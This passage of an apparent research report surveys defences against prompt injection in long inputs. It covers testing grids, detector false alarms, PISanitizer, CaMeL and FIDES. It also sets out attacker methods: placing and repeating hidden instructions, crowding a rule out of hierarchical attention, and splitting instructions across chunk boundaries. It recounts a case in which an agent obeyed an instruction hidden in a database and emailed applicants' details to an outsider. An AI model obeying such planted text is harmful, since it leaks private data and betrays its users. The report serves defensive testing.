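Tests on short inputs are weak evidence about long ones. MetaSecAlign 8B resisted every attack when given only a paper's abstract but failed on most full papers. On the real resumes that Liu and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with no defence and 100% with MetaSecAlign 8B. A developer should therefore claim protection only up to the longest input tested.

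A rule stated once may also lose its effect, as the warning before the text did for the Llama model that Phan and colleagues tested. The rule can also disappear if the software summarizes an agent's history to save space and leaves the rule out. Repeating the rule near the end may help with the first problem, but ordinary code outside the model can handle both. For example, the company's email software could block any message that has customer records attached and an outside recipient.

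Third, a security model should assume that a filter's detection rate depends on where an unsafe passage appears in the input. The guardrails in *LongGuard* detected about half as many unsafe passages in the middle of the longest inputs as at the ends, so a security model should use the detection rate at the filter's worst depth and the greatest input length.

Finally, attackers have considerable control over position. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the user's request, the whole document and the model's parameters, and can insert text anywhere. The supplier is weaker, because the assistant may read the proposal alongside files that the supplier has never seen. But the supplier can choose how deep in the proposal to place an instruction, repeat it in several places and add long appendices. The supplier can also try again. An attack that works 2%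 of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

### A test over length, depth, share and source

A test plan should vary these conditions separately. One workable grid has:

- three input lengths: 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 tokens
- five depths: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1
- three amounts of hostile text: a single instruction of about 50 tokens, 1% of the input and 10% of the input
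- four sources: an uploaded document, an email, a web page and a code file.

A single instruction makes up a smaller share of a longer input, so without the fixed percentages, the test could not separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution.

Running 100 trials in each of the grid's 180 cells would require the model to read about 1.03 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $8,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's base price of $8 per million. Running the same grid without attacks would show how often the defence raises false alarms or spoils ordinary work.

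The report should give the attack success rate in the worst cell as well as the mean. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in 179 cells and 80% of the time in the remaining one, the mean is only 1.4%, but an attacker who finds that cell will usually succeed. But the highest measured rate overstates the danger. If the true rate were 5% everywhere, the highest of 180 measured rates would be about 12% by chance, so the tester should retest the worst few cells with fresh trials.

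A configuration with no successful attacks in testing is not necessarily safe. After 100 failed attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 3.7%. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made 949 attempts for each model and defence, which lowers that limit to 0.4% if all of them fail.

The wording of the attack can matter more than any of these conditions. Geng and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-3.1-8B as it matched a summary to one of 30 paragraphs. A standard injection succeeded 27% of the time. GCG, which uses the model's parameters to search for a more effective suffix, succeeded 94% of the time. It took up to 500 search steps per attack, so a tester could use standard wording for the full grid and optimized attacks for the worst cells.

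### What hierarchical attention adds to the test

In a model with hierarchical attention, block selection determines whether a layer attends to the standing rule, the hostile text or the evidence for an answer, so an attacker could target the selection too. Hierarchical Global Attention, for example, selects 16 chunks of 64 tokens. An attacker could displace the chunk containing the rule with 16 hostile chunks that match the current query better, which would take only 1,024 tokens, or 0.8% of a 131,072-token input. A rule in the first 128 tokens would be safe from this because the model always attends to them, but many developers' instructions are longer than that.

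Displacing a rule completely would be harder than this calculation suggests, because different heads and layers can select different chunks. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, some layers also attend to a compressed version of the whole text, although compression can lose details of a rule.

A tester with access to the model should record which blocks the model selects in each cell and add a condition in which the harmless text closely resembles the user's request. Rerunning the worst cells with more blocks selected would show whether selection contributes to the failures. The guardrail needs the same check if it uses a different kind of attention, since it may miss a passage that the main model selects. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues compare hierarchical with full attention under attack, so their results don't show whether block selection helps the attacker or the defender.

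### The cost of scanning in chunks

Scanning a long input in chunks reduces dilution, but false alarms accumulate. An input of 131,072 tokens contains 64 chunks of 2,048 tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks and its errors are independent, the share of clean inputs it flags is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

To flag only 1% of clean inputs, it needs a false-alarm rate per chunk of

1 − 0.99^(1/64) ≈ 0.016%

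or about one clean chunk in 6,400.

A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but misses more attacks. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and hostile chunks follow bell curves of equal width, with hostile chunks scoring three standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of clean chunks catches 75% of hostile ones, while one that flags 0.016% of clean chunks catches only 27%. If one input in a thousand contained an attack in a single chunk, the stricter detector would raise about 37 false alarms for every attack it caught.

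Current guardrails appear to be far from this target. In *LongGuard*, the share of safe inputs they flagged rose from 14.2% for one 512-word chunk to 34.9% for 64 chunks. Independent errors at 14.2% per chunk would have led them to flag nearly every 64-chunk input. The lower rate doesn't show that the errors were correlated, because only one part of each input came from a safety benchmark, and the rest was encyclopedia text that guardrails had already screened. If the added text caused the whole increase, the guardrails flagged roughly 0.4% of those chunks, more than 25 times the target.

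An attacker may also place an instruction across a chunk boundary so that neither part looks suspicious. Overlapping each chunk with half of the previous one prevents this for instructions shorter than 1,024 tokens, but it increases the number of chunks to 127 and nearly doubles the text to scan.

Computing time is a smaller problem than dealing with the flagged documents, especially if people have to review them. With full attention, the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the length, so processing 64 equal chunks separately takes only one sixty-fourth as many comparisons as processing the whole input at once.

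### Defences that rely on reading the text well

The simplest defence is to repeat the user's task after the untrusted text. This worked well in Phan and colleagues' tests but did almost nothing in two other studies. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average attack success rate across six kinds of task only from 74% to 72%. In LongPIBench, attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time with the repeated task and 94% to 100% without it.

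The results may differ because of the attacks or the models. Geng and colleagues combined several tricks, including a fake completed answer and an order to ignore earlier instructions, while LongPIBench used an attack written as if it came from someone in authority. Both studies tested an 8-billion-parameter model, while the models in the study with more favorable results had 70 billion and 30 billion parameters. Repeating the task is still worth trying, but a security model shouldn't depend on it.

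AI companies also train models to give some text priority over other text. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above material from third parties. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, this way. Geng and colleagues' combined attack never worked on it in two summarization tasks, but worked 26% of the time with questions about research papers and 50% of the time with code completion. Even GPT-5, which resisted most of their attacks, followed 68% of the injections in code completion.

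PISanitizer, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, tries to remove hostile instructions before the main model reads the text. It makes use of the fact that an effective injection has to attract a model's attention:

- A small model reads the document with an instruction to do whatever the document says, and generates a single token.
- The software measures how much attention that token pays to each token in the document. It averages over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer's value.
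- It smooths the values, groups nearby peaks and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold.
- It repeats the process until nothing exceeds the threshold, up to five times.

The researchers tested it on inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, with the injection at a random position. The table shows the range of attack success over six tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, together with two costs measured on clean inputs:

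| Defence | Combined attack (%) | GCG attack (%) | Accuracy in matching a summary to a paragraph (%) | Average time per input (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27–97 | 82–100 | 100 | 9.6 |
| Task repeated | 42–98 | 92–100 | 99 | 12.4 |
| MetaSecAlign | 0–58 | 85–100 | 99 | 14.9 |
| PromptLocate | 0–5 | 0–7 | 27 | 761.2 |
| PISanitizer | 0–1 | 0–2 | 100 | 10.1 |

PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from clean documents. After an attack, it usually restored performance to near its normal level, though code completion still scored slightly lower (0.37 instead of 0.42). None of the six methods attackers used to evade it, such as separating the words of an instruction with meaningless tokens, succeeded more than 4% of the time.

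These are strong results, but they don't justify the same confidence at 131,072 tokens. PromptLocate also looked effective here, letting through at most 7% of attacks, yet it let through 45% on LongPIBench. PISanitizer depends on attention, which longer inputs dilute. If attention to an injection were inversely proportional to input length, it would be 6.6 times weaker at 131,072 tokens than at 20,000, and might no longer reach the threshold. The guardrails' attention in *LongGuard* fell much more slowly than that, so this failure is possible but not certain.

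The limit of five passes is a clearer weakness. Each pass deletes only one group of tokens, and the researchers tested at most three copies of an instruction. A long document has room for ten widely separated copies, and five passes could leave half of them. The defender could allow more passes, but this would take more computation.

Reading less text avoids some of these problems. If the assistant needs only 16,384 tokens from the supplier's proposal, a scanner checks 8 chunks instead of 64, and a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk flags about 8% of clean inputs instead of 47%. The attacker also has less room for padding and repeated instructions. But the assistant may leave out something it needs, and a supplier who can guess the user's question can write hostile text that closely matches it.

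### Designs that restrict actions

Some designs, such as CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), limit what an agent can do regardless of what untrusted text it reads. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's proposal and email the summary to a manager. A privileged model receives the request but not the proposal, and writes a short program that fetches the proposal, gets a summary and emails it to the manager. A second, quarantined model reads the proposal and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text and can check each action against a policy before carrying it out.

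If the proposal contains an instruction to send customer records elsewhere, that instruction can't add the step to the program, regardless of its depth or the amount of surrounding text. The proposal can still influence a choice already in the program, such as whether to approve an offer below a certain price. It can also make the quarantined model write a false summary.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark to systems in which one agent gives work to others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted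 every attack without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the second included a summary of that text in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced the attack success rate to zero.

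CaMeL lowered agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 multi-step tasks in managing industrial equipment, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before anyone knows what the data contain. If a document reveals that another step is needed, the agent can't add it. The drop may be larger for work on long documents, since users often don't know in advance what they will find.

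Information-flow control is a more flexible approach. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may see it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. Before a consequential action such as sending an email, FIDES checks the labels of everything that could have influenced the decision.

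A label applies to a document wherever it appears in the input, so position doesn't matter, but length still does because one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If 5% of items are untrusted, a context with 50 independent items contains at least one of them 92% of the time, and the software would then block many legitimate actions. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text outside the main model's context and giving that model only a reference to it. When a task requires information from the text, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it, for example with only yes or no.

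The table shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed with no attack present, in percent:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, none of the attacks that the researchers counted as real injections succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without checks. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES's average task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, but it was about 34 points lower than that of the agent with no protection. A stronger model narrowed the gap. With OpenAI's o1, which is now old, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

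The test also made labeling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it may trust too many and leave an opening, or trust too few and block more legitimate work.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES ensures that an answer is correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They did not count attacks that only changed text as real injections. Most LongPIBench attacks are of this kind, since they try to influence a judgment. Against them, the defender still has to rely on the model's judgment, input cleaning or a person who reads the original document.

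The untrusted label must also stay attached to the text after the agent has finished reading. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that hostile text can influence an agent after rewording, through the decisions it affects, or in a later session through the agent's memory. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, traced such influence better than FIDES in 400 test scenarios, but it can't block an action in time because it examines records of what an agent has already done. If the assistant saves a summary of the supplier's proposal without the label, it may trust the same hostile instruction when it next reads the summary.
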